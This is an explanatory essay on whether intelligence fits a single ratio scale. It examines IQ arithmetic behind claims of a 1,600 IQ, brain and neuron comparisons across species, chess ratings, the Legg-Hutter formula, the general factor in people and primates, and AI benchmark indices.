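- An interval scale also gives meaningful differences. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, as Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, points out, and 68 is not twice 50.
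- A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples have meaning too. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Temperature works this way if we count from absolute zero, and then 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

Stevens gave a way to tell them apart. If a scale works just as well after we add the same number to every value, multiples mean nothing on it. If it also works just as well after we square every value, differences mean nothing either.

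Real scales don't always fit these categories. For example, a researcher may know that the steps on a scale are unequal but that none is more than three times as large as another. Larroulet Philippi places such a scale between ordinal and interval. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that people who use Stevens's categories still ignore criticisms as old as the categories themselves. Even so, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and claims about multiples of intelligence face the same problem.

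### An IQ of 1,600

To produce IQ scores, a test company gives its test to a large sample of people, ranks their results and fits the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than about 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98% gets 130. An IQ score therefore indicates how a person ranks within a population. If everyone became twice as good at the test, the company would adjust its scoring to keep the average at 100.

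Gawdat multiplies these scores. In The Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, a 2023 podcast, he put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and Einstein's at 160. He said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than the version before it, and that another improvement of that size would mean an IQ of 1,600. People would then have no idea what the machine was talking about, he said, like someone with an IQ in the 70s listening to Einstein explain relativity. In a speech that May, *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*, Gawdat (2023) instead mentioned "some assumptions" that GPT-4 was already ten times as intelligent as Einstein, again with an IQ of 1,600.

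The 155 may come from Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test*, whose author estimated a verbal IQ of 155 from five subtests. There is no record that Einstein took a modern IQ test. Gawdat also said in another podcast, Young and Profiting's *Ex-Google Officer Warns About the Dangers of AI*, that most people have an IQ of 122, although the designers of the scale put the average at 100.

But the multiplication would fail even with perfect data. An IQ of 1,600 is 1,500 points, or 100 standard deviations, above the mean. On a bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195, a little over six standard deviations above the mean, and only one person in roughly 10^2,174 would score 1,600. No population could be large enough to make that rank meaningful, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

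Actual tests stop much sooner. The current Wechsler test for adults reports overall scores only up to 160, according to RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests. Too few people score above about 150 to form a comparison group. Of the 2,200 children whose results set the norms for a related test, only 16 got 150 or more on any of its combined scores.

The zero on the scale is also arbitrary. Statisticians often set the mean of a bell curve at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. On that scale the average person scores 0, so anything "ten times as intelligent" as the average person would also score 0. Einstein's 160 becomes 4, and ten times that is 40, which converts back to an IQ of 700 instead of 1,600.

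Experts disagree about whether even differences in IQ have a fixed meaning, such as whether the step from 100 to 115 is as large as the step from 145 to 160. Stevens thought that intelligence tests gave ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and that nobody needed to define zero intelligence. According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, by 1959 he listed standard scores as interval, with a question mark. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025) classes IQ as an interval scale without the question mark, but also not as a ratio scale. The category between ordinal and interval that Larroulet Philippi describes seems about right. On any of these views, "ten times Einstein" has no meaning in IQ points.

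According to the description of The Diary of a CEO's *You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!* (2026), Gawdat will explain how AI can give the listener "a 400-point IQ boost". An interval scale permits addition, unlike multiplication, but 400 points is almost 27 standard deviations, so this figure is also far beyond the range of any test.

The physicist Stephen Hsu made a more serious attempt to go beyond the human range, and arrived at the same distance from the mean. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average. (Alexander gives this as an IQ of about 1,000, but it is 1,600.)

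Hsu's estimate is additive, meaning it treats intelligence as the sum of many small genetic effects. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and each has a good and a bad version that are equally common. A typical person has about 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations.

The calculation assumes that each good version adds the same amount no matter which others a person has. This may be roughly true of people alive today, who all have a mixture, but not of someone with every good version. For instance, two genes might help in the same way, so that having both is little better than having one. The brain also has physical limits. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin explains that the fibres connecting neurons become too noisy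 to use below about 150 to 200 nanometres thick, and that the brain's thinnest fibres are already close to that. Alexander compares Hsu's result to a nutritional supplement that makes people grow five light years tall. Still, Hsu's estimate doesn't depend on where zero is, because it measures differences from the mean in standard deviations.

### Mouse, chimpanzee and person

Brain size does have a true zero, so it can be compared in multiples, but a larger brain doesn't always mean a smarter animal. Large animals need large brains just to run their bodies. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Biologists therefore use the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. People score 7.5, which means our brains are 7.5 times as heavy as expected for our body size.

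Alexander uses this quotient to test Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost together. He lists quotients of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people if measured by ratio (5 against 3), but smaller if measured by difference (2 against 5). Alexander writes that he doesn't know which comparison to use. One of his readers suggested logarithms, and another replied that subtracting logarithms is the same as comparing ratios.

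Both calculations are correct for brain size. To apply them to intelligence, we would need to know how intelligence depends on the quotient, and many rules are possible. If intelligence rose with the square of the quotient, the mouse, chimpanzee and person would score 0.25, 6.25 and 56.25. The gap from mouse to chimpanzee would then be a factor of 25 or a difference of 6, and the gap from chimpanzee to person would be a factor of 9 or a difference of 50. Any rule in which intelligence rises with the quotient puts the three in the same order, but we can't determine the right spacing from facts about brain size.

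The encephalization quotient is a ratio scale for relative brain size, but it doesn't even reliably rank species by intelligence. According to Scientific American, some monkeys have a quotient of 4.8 and bottlenose dolphins have 5.3, both roughly twice Alexander's figure for chimpanzees. Few people who study animals would conclude that those monkeys are smarter than chimpanzees.

### Counting a fly's neurons

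We can check whether a billion fits Gawdat's comparison of Einstein with a house fly by counting neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Scientific American gives 86 billion neurons for the human brain. For human synapses, Fortune (2023) gives 100 trillion, and Carlsmith's range goes up to 1 quadrillion.

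| | Person | Fruit fly | Person divided by fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 139,255 | about 620,000 |
| Synapses | 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion | about 50 million | 2 million to 20 million |

The ratio for neurons would have to be about 1,600 times larger to reach a billion, and the ratio for synapses 50 to 500 times larger. A house fly is bigger than a fruit fly and probably has more neurons, which would make the ratios even smaller. By these counts, Gawdat's billionfold gap is much larger than the gap between a human and a fly.

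But neither ratio measures intelligence. If a surgeon could reconnect all of Einstein's neurons at random, the counts would stay the same and he would no longer be able to think. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, yet the honeybee finds its way through mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do. It also matters a great deal what the neurons are for, and 97% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates its steps.

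The neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke looked for a better predictor of intelligence across species. Roth says intelligence correlates tightly only with the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, together with how fast they work. A fly has no cortex, so its count would be zero, and the ratio of Einstein's count to the fly's would be undefined.

Counts are no better for measuring machine intelligence. In an interview covered by Fortune, Hinton said that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, about a hundredth of the number in a human brain. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. These comparisons favor opposite sides, and neither shows whether people or machines are more intelligent. Hinton suggested that the machine might have a better way of learning.

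### Where a billion comes from

Computing power is the one quantity in this debate that grows by factors of a billion. It has a true zero, so multiples of it are meaningful, and Kurzweil, Gawdat's source for the figure, plotted it.

In Thought Economics, Gawdat also argues from computing, asking readers to imagine the power of AI doubling every year. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about 1.07 billion, so annual doubling from 2019 would reach that factor in 2049, the year in his forecast. He doesn't show how he reached that year, so the match may be a coincidence.

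He also mentions Google's quantum computer Sycamore, which took 200 seconds to solve a problem that Google said would take the fastest ordinary computer 10,000 years. That is a factor of about 1.6 billion. However, Google had chosen a problem that suits quantum computers, and IBM soon argued that an ordinary supercomputer could solve it in two and a half days, which would reduce the factor to about 1,000. Neither figure measures how fast such a machine would be at any other problem.

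At its recent rate, growth in computing would reach a factor of a billion much sooner than Gawdat predicted. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these increase what they call effective compute 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. If the trend lasted, effective compute would grow a billionfold in nine years and 10 billionfold in ten.

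They doubt that anyone can be sure it will last, particularly the growth in spending. Even without that growth, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold each year, or about a millionfold in ten years.

People could use a billion times as much computing to run a huge number of copies of an AI. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten years of the full trend would allow more copies of each AI running today than there are people on Earth. Those copies would be an enormous workforce, but each would be only as intelligent as the original.

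Developers could instead use the extra computing power to build better systems. The result would then depend on how ability grows with effective compute. If ability rises in proportion, a billionfold increase in compute makes ability a billion times greater. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one equal step of ability, a billionfold increase adds nine steps. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between. A billionfold increase is a reasonable forecast for computing power, and most of the disagreement about intelligence is over how much ability that increase would add.

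### What a chess rating can and can't measure

In chess we can see what happens when a scale measures ability directly. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates players by their results against each other. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings this is 50%. With a difference of 400 points it is 1/1.1, or about 91%, and with 800 points it is about 99%.

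The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction. This means the scale has no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. With the extra 1,000 points, their ratings would be 3,800 and 2,400, a ratio of about 1.6. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI tests into one score, also has an arbitrary zero.

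Elo does allow one kind of multiple. A player who leads by 400 rating points is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker player, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A ratio of a billion to one would therefore take a lead of 3,600 points. This gives "a billion times better at chess" a clear meaning that we could in principle test.

It also shows that a billion times the computing need not give a billion times the ability. Suppose each doubling of a chess program's speed added 50 points to its rating. Thirty doublings would make it about a billion times as fast and add 1,500 rating points. The faster program would be expected to score 99.98% against the slower one, which is about 5,600 game points for each one it lost, rather than a billion.

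The rules of a game can also limit how far ahead anyone can get. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always draw, so even a perfect machine has no lead over the child. Chess is far harder, but a player who draws one game in 500 against a perfect opponent and loses the rest is only about 1,200 points behind. For the gap to be a billion to one, the weaker player would have to draw no more than one game in 500 million. So how far a machine can surpass the best human depends on the task as well as on the machine.

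### A formula for every task

Legg and Hutter tried to measure ability over all tasks at once. In 2007 they turned their definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which could be a person, a fly or a computer program.
- μ is an environment that gives rewards, such as a maze with a prize at the end. In effect it is a task.
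- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that task, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen universal computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the task receives. A task that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
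- Σ means that we add up the results for every task that a computer could run.
- Υ(π) is the Legg-Hutter score.

This score comes closer to a ratio scale of intelligence than anything else in this section. It applies to all agents, and an agent that never earned any reward would score zero. But nobody can calculate it, because no program can compute K for every task. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only informally, to support their continuum of machine intelligence, which ends at a theoretical best possible agent.

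The weights cause a further problem because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, notes that switching to another universal computer changes Kolmogorov complexity (K) by at most a constant. But adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. If a description becomes 20 bits longer, the task's weight falls by a factor of about a million.

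Suppose there are only two tasks, a maze and a card game. Ada earns 0.9 of the possible reward in the maze and 0.2 in the card game. Ben earns 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. One universal computer has built-in commands for mazes, so describing the maze takes 1 bit and describing the card game takes 3. Another has built-in commands for cards, so the two lengths are reversed.

| Universal computer | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | Ada's score | Ben's score |
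|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for mazes | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Built for cards | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2125 | 0.4375 |

Ada is nearly twice as intelligent as Ben on the computer built for mazes and less than half as intelligent on the one built for cards, though neither of them has changed. Jan Leike and Hutter proved a much stronger result in a 2015 paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any agent that a computer can run, however foolish, there is a universal computer that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the score is entirely subjective. Only an agent that dominates another keeps its lead whatever the weights are.

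Legg and Hutter justify giving more weight to simple tasks by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by performance across many environments but reject this justification. They find "simplicity" vague, expect that superintelligent machines might disagree about it as much as people do, and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that the world contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, or cells and mammals.

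This is a strong objection to the particular weights, but not to having weights. There are infinitely many tasks, so some have to count for less than others or the total could be infinite. One could give more weight to tasks people care about, an option Genewein and colleagues mention, but the result would then measure usefulness to people rather than intelligence in general.

### How an upper limit restricts multiples

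The weights in the Legg-Hutter formula add up to no more than 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so no agent can score above 1. If people score 0.1, no agent can score more than ten times as much. A machine could score a billion times as much as people only if people scored one billionth or less.

That would be a very low score. A single task that takes 29 bits to describe, less information than four typed letters, has a weight of about 1.9 billionths. A person who earned the full reward in just one such task would score too high for any machine to score a billion times more. People can surely do some tasks that simple, unless every task we are good at has a very long description on the universal computer.

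Even with a limit like this, a machine could have an enormous practical advantage. If people get 90% of the answers right on some test, a machine can't get more than 1.11 times as many. But it could make a billionth as many mistakes, with one error in 10 billion answers where people make one in ten. For a pilot or a surgeon, this difference would be very important. Unlike a forecast of a billionfold increase in intelligence, a forecast of a billionfold reduction in mistakes at a named task would make sense and could turn out to be true or false.

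Other tasks are limited by missing information. Dominitz and Manski give the example of surveys that many people don't answer. In July 2025 the response rate for the household survey behind the official US unemployment figures was about 67%. Suppose half of the respondents to such a survey answer yes to a question. If all the nonrespondents would have said no, the true share of yes answers is 33.5%, and if they would all have said yes, it is 66.5%. Surveying more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow this range, and neither does thinking harder about the replies, unless one makes assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

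Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the dominant kind of AI will outperform people at problems like this. They may be too pessimistic. They also say that a different source of data, such as government records of people's incomes, can narrow the range, and a clever machine might be good at finding one. But its advantage would then come from the new data. Given only the original replies, a machine a billion times as fast as a person would reach the same range.

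Choi proposes a measure called intelligence density, which has a true zero and no upper limit. It is the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give, divided by the number of bits needed to describe the system. A rock scores zero. A logic gate, one of the simplest components of a computer chip, has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is 1/4. A multiplication table with 100 entries takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01.

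Dividing one density by the other therefore makes the logic gate about 26 times as intelligent as the multiplication table. Hardly anyone would accept this as a comparison of intelligence, even though the arithmetic is correct. Choi puts little weight on such figures and looks instead at how the density changes as problems get bigger. A short program that can multiply numbers of any length has a density that grows without limit, because its description stays the same size while the number of answers it can give keeps rising. By this standard, the program in a pocket calculator, which can only do arithmetic, would eventually be a billion times as intelligent as the logic gate if it had enough memory.

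## Whether abilities rise together in people, animals and AI systems

Placing minds on a single line of intelligence is useful if minds that are better at one task tend to be better at others too. Shirt sizes work for the same reason. People with broad chests also tend to have long arms and thick necks, so small, medium or large is a fair summary of their measurements, even though no size fits anyone perfectly. If abilities vary independently, a mind's place on the line depends mostly on how much weight someone chose to give each ability, which was Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about composite scores.

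Researchers have looked for abilities that rise together in people, animals and AI systems, and have found some version of the pattern in all three.

### Four tests and one factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that one is no help in predicting the other. Suppose several hundred people take four tests, with these invented results:

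| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman gave each test a loading, its correlation with the unseen general factor, so that multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them. Here the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. Vocabulary and arithmetic give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, puzzles and memory give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the other four pairs also match. Four loadings would rarely reproduce six correlations by chance. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers look for the loadings that fit best.

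Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores (the variance) that the factor accounts for. In this example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average about 44%. The rest comes from skills specific to each test and from luck on the day. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance. It gives 57% for this table because it also includes some of what is specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

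In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out that a general factor doesn't show that the scores have a common cause. Suppose a brain has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis will then find a general factor, although nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

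The factor also describes only the group that took the tests. Nearly all adults can hold a conversation, so this ability hardly affects a factor based on adults' scores, even though it is an obvious difference between adults and chimpanzees.

### Why people's scores go together

In people, the tendency of abilities to rise together is very robust. In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged human abilities in a hierarchy, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities above them and a general ability at the top. Most of his data came from Western countries. In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham collected 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries, covering more than 50,000 people, and found a general factor in 94 of them. On average, the first factor explained about 46% of the variance.

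Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how such a hierarchy can reconcile Spearman's view with that of Louis Thurstone, who in 1938 proposed seven separate primary abilities, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. They also note that test results predict how long people live, how healthy they are and how well they do at school and at work, which means the tests measure more than skill at taking tests.

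Still, a person's abilities can be quite uneven when one factor explains about half of the variance. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, someone who beats about 98% of people on one will on average beat about 84% on the other. About one in eight of these high scorers will be below average on the other test.

Psychologists disagree about what the general factor is. Spearman came to think of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested the speed at which a brain processes information or the capacity of working memory. Others follow Thomson and deny that any single thing lies behind it. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, which makes arithmetic problems easier to follow. Through many such effects, abilities that began as independent become correlated. Kristóf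 Kovacs and Andrew Conway argued in 2016 that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, particularly the ones that control attention.

Correlations between abilities can't show which of these theories is right, because the theories all predict roughly the same correlations. If a single property of the brain raises every ability, a machine with much more of that property might be better at everything. If abilities instead rise together because of the way children develop, they need not rise together in a machine that develops differently.

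Abilities that are correlated across people can also change in opposite directions as a person ages. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid abilities, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ones, such as vocabulary, which depend on what they have learned. Pothos and Widdows report that fluid abilities decline with age while crystallized ones increase. Someone may have a larger vocabulary at 70 than at 30 but be slower at new puzzles, and a single line can't show both changes.

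### A tree instead of a ladder

Psychologists who studied animals used to compare a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey as if these were stages on the way to a human being. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this practice in a 1969 paper subtitled *Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. These animals are on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, and none evolved from another, so arranging them in a series can't show how intelligence developed. To learn that, researchers have to compare species in a way that reveals what their common ancestors were like.

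Kelly's later objection to the ladder was similar, and it has the same limit, since species on separate branches can still differ in ability.

A more serious problem is that it is hard to test different species fairly. In 1982 Euan Macphail concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. A goldfish may do worse than a rat because it sees the apparatus poorly, cares less about the food or has trouble making the required movement. An experimenter has to vary the reward, the animal's hunger and the task before attributing the result to intelligence. Macphail made an exception for people because of language. On this view, the mouse and the chimpanzee in Yudkowsky's drawing would be at the same point, and people would be at a separate one.

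Few specialists now accept Macphail's claim. It is hard to refute because a defender can always blame the test when an animal fails, but that also makes it less informative. It is still a good warning that a failure may be due to the test, and this applies equally to tests that compare people with machines.

The best evidence that animals' intelligence can be ranked along a single line comes from primates. In 2006, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson pooled laboratory results from nine kinds of experiment. They found that groups of primates that did well in one kind tended to do well in the others, with the great apes in the lead. In a 2007 follow-up, Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted this overall performance better than the other brain measures they compared. The encephalization quotient, which Alexander used to check the spacing in Yudkowsky's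 drawing, was a poor predictor.

In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of new behaviours, learning from others, tool use, deception, and getting at hidden food such as nuts in shells across 62 primate species. They adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. All five measures rose together, and one component captured more than 60% of the variance. The resulting ranking of species agreed with their performance in the laboratory.

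The counts have weaknesses. An ape fishing for termites with a stick can count as both using a tool and getting at hidden food, and observers who expect chimpanzees to be clever may report more examples of it. But field reports and laboratory tests are unlikely to share all the same faults, so a single scale of ability seems a fair rough summary for non-human primates.

In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the wider evidence on whether some members of a species are generally more able than others and, separately, whether some species are generally more able than others. There is decent evidence for differences between individuals in rodents. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found a factor that explained 38% of the variance. For most other animals, the samples are small or the results conflict. Even where both patterns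 exist, they may have different causes. Some mice may do better than others because they carry fewer harmful mutations, as Grace suggested of people, while a species may do better because it has a bigger brain.

The rule about brain size also does not hold outside the primates. Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, although a crow's brain weighs less than a twentieth as much as a chimpanzee's.

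### Toddlers, chimpanzees and bees

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution someone had demonstrated or using a person's gestures to find food.

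On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right 74% of the time and both kinds of ape around 35%. The gap between the children and the chimpanzees therefore depends on how we weight the two kinds of task. It is about zero on the physical tasks, about 39 percentage points on the social ones, and about 20 if both count equally.

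Critics such as David Leavens have objected that comparisons like this confuse the effects of species with the effects of circumstances. Humans ran the social tests, so only the children were tested by their own species, and the children had also grown up among adults who routinely pointed at things for them. This may explain part of the social gap. It doesn't undermine the tie on physical tasks, because any unfairness to the apes would have lowered their scores there too.

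However, the tie is with toddlers, and it doesn't last. The same children would go on to learn to read and count, largely from other people. Herrmann and colleagues argued that early social skills make this learning possible, so a gap in social skills alone at age two and a half could lead to gaps in nearly all abilities by adulthood.

In one famous experiment, a chimpanzee seemed to outperform adult humans. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed chimpanzees and university students five numerals on a touchscreen for a fraction of a second, then covered them with white squares. The subjects had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals appeared for only 0.21 seconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu still got about 80% of the trials right, compared with about 40% for the students.

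But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. After Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task in 2009, the trainees matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result with two other trained volunteers in 2010. So nobody has shown that chimpanzees have better memories than people. Still, Ayumu did about as well as practised adults, which counts against any scale that treats a chimpanzee as simply a much weaker version of a person.

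Insects can learn more than comparisons with flies imply. A fruit fly that gets an electric shock along with a smell later avoids that smell. Honeybees can learn a rule. In an experiment that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, bees saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and found sugar by choosing the same colour inside. When the experimenters replaced the colours with striped patterns, the bees chose the matching pattern without further training.

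Bumblebees can also learn from each other. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bees watch another bee roll the farthest of three balls to a target for a reward. When their turn came, the observers usually rolled the nearest ball instead, so they had not just copied the movement. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that some bumblebees learned to open a two-step puzzle box by watching trained bees, although none had worked it out alone.

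These results make it harder to say how far down the scale an insect should go, because people once used abilities such as learning the rule "choose the same one" to mark off the higher animals. Still, the results don't bring a bee close to a person. The experimenters often had to train the bees patiently in stages, and the tasks were similar to what bees do with flowers.

### One number for an AI model

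AI systems are easier to test than animals, since a model can take hundreds of tests. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and needed three factors to describe the results, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor using 591 language models and 12 tests. But many models in a collection that large are closely related to the same few models, so they offer less independent evidence than 591 unrelated people would.

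Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that does well in mathematics will probably also do well in a quite different area.

Some of the correlation between AI benchmarks comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations when the models span a long period. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. A common factor among models released at different times may show only that developers have improved everything.

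Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on newer benchmarks. The main component captures about half of the variance, and every benchmark counts positively towards it. The next component, which is of borderline statistical significance, combines strength at agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions by itself, with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

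The author considers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Spearman and Thomson had the same dispute about people, but it should be easier to investigate in AI, because researchers can train a model on one skill and test it on the rest, while they can't redesign a child's brain to see which abilities change together.

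The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the common factor into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the chess rating curve, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch AI explains that the approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams.

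For example, suppose α is 1 throughout and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on it, which corresponds to a capability of 1. Model A also scores 50% on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 1. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 2. The formula predicts that Model B would score 88% on the old benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula assumes that one number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", as they admit. It still accounts for an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

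The index, which Epoch AI now bases on 41 benchmarks, has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and compares the result to an IQ test. It is an interval scale, so a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the paper's original units (2.65 versus 1.81), but 15% higher on the published scale.

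Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had found that the top score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The record in June 2026 was about 162, so the top score rose roughly 12 points in the next five months.

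How impressive a gain looks depends on the unit here too. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Steady growth on the index would therefore be exponential growth in time horizon, and there is no more reason to treat one scale as the true measure of intelligence than the other. If that relationship still held, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would mean its time horizon was about twice as long.

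### Uneven machines

An index can rank models well on average and still hide large differences between them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

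Scores from November 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports, show how much the gap between the same models can change from task to task:

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
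| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% | not reported |

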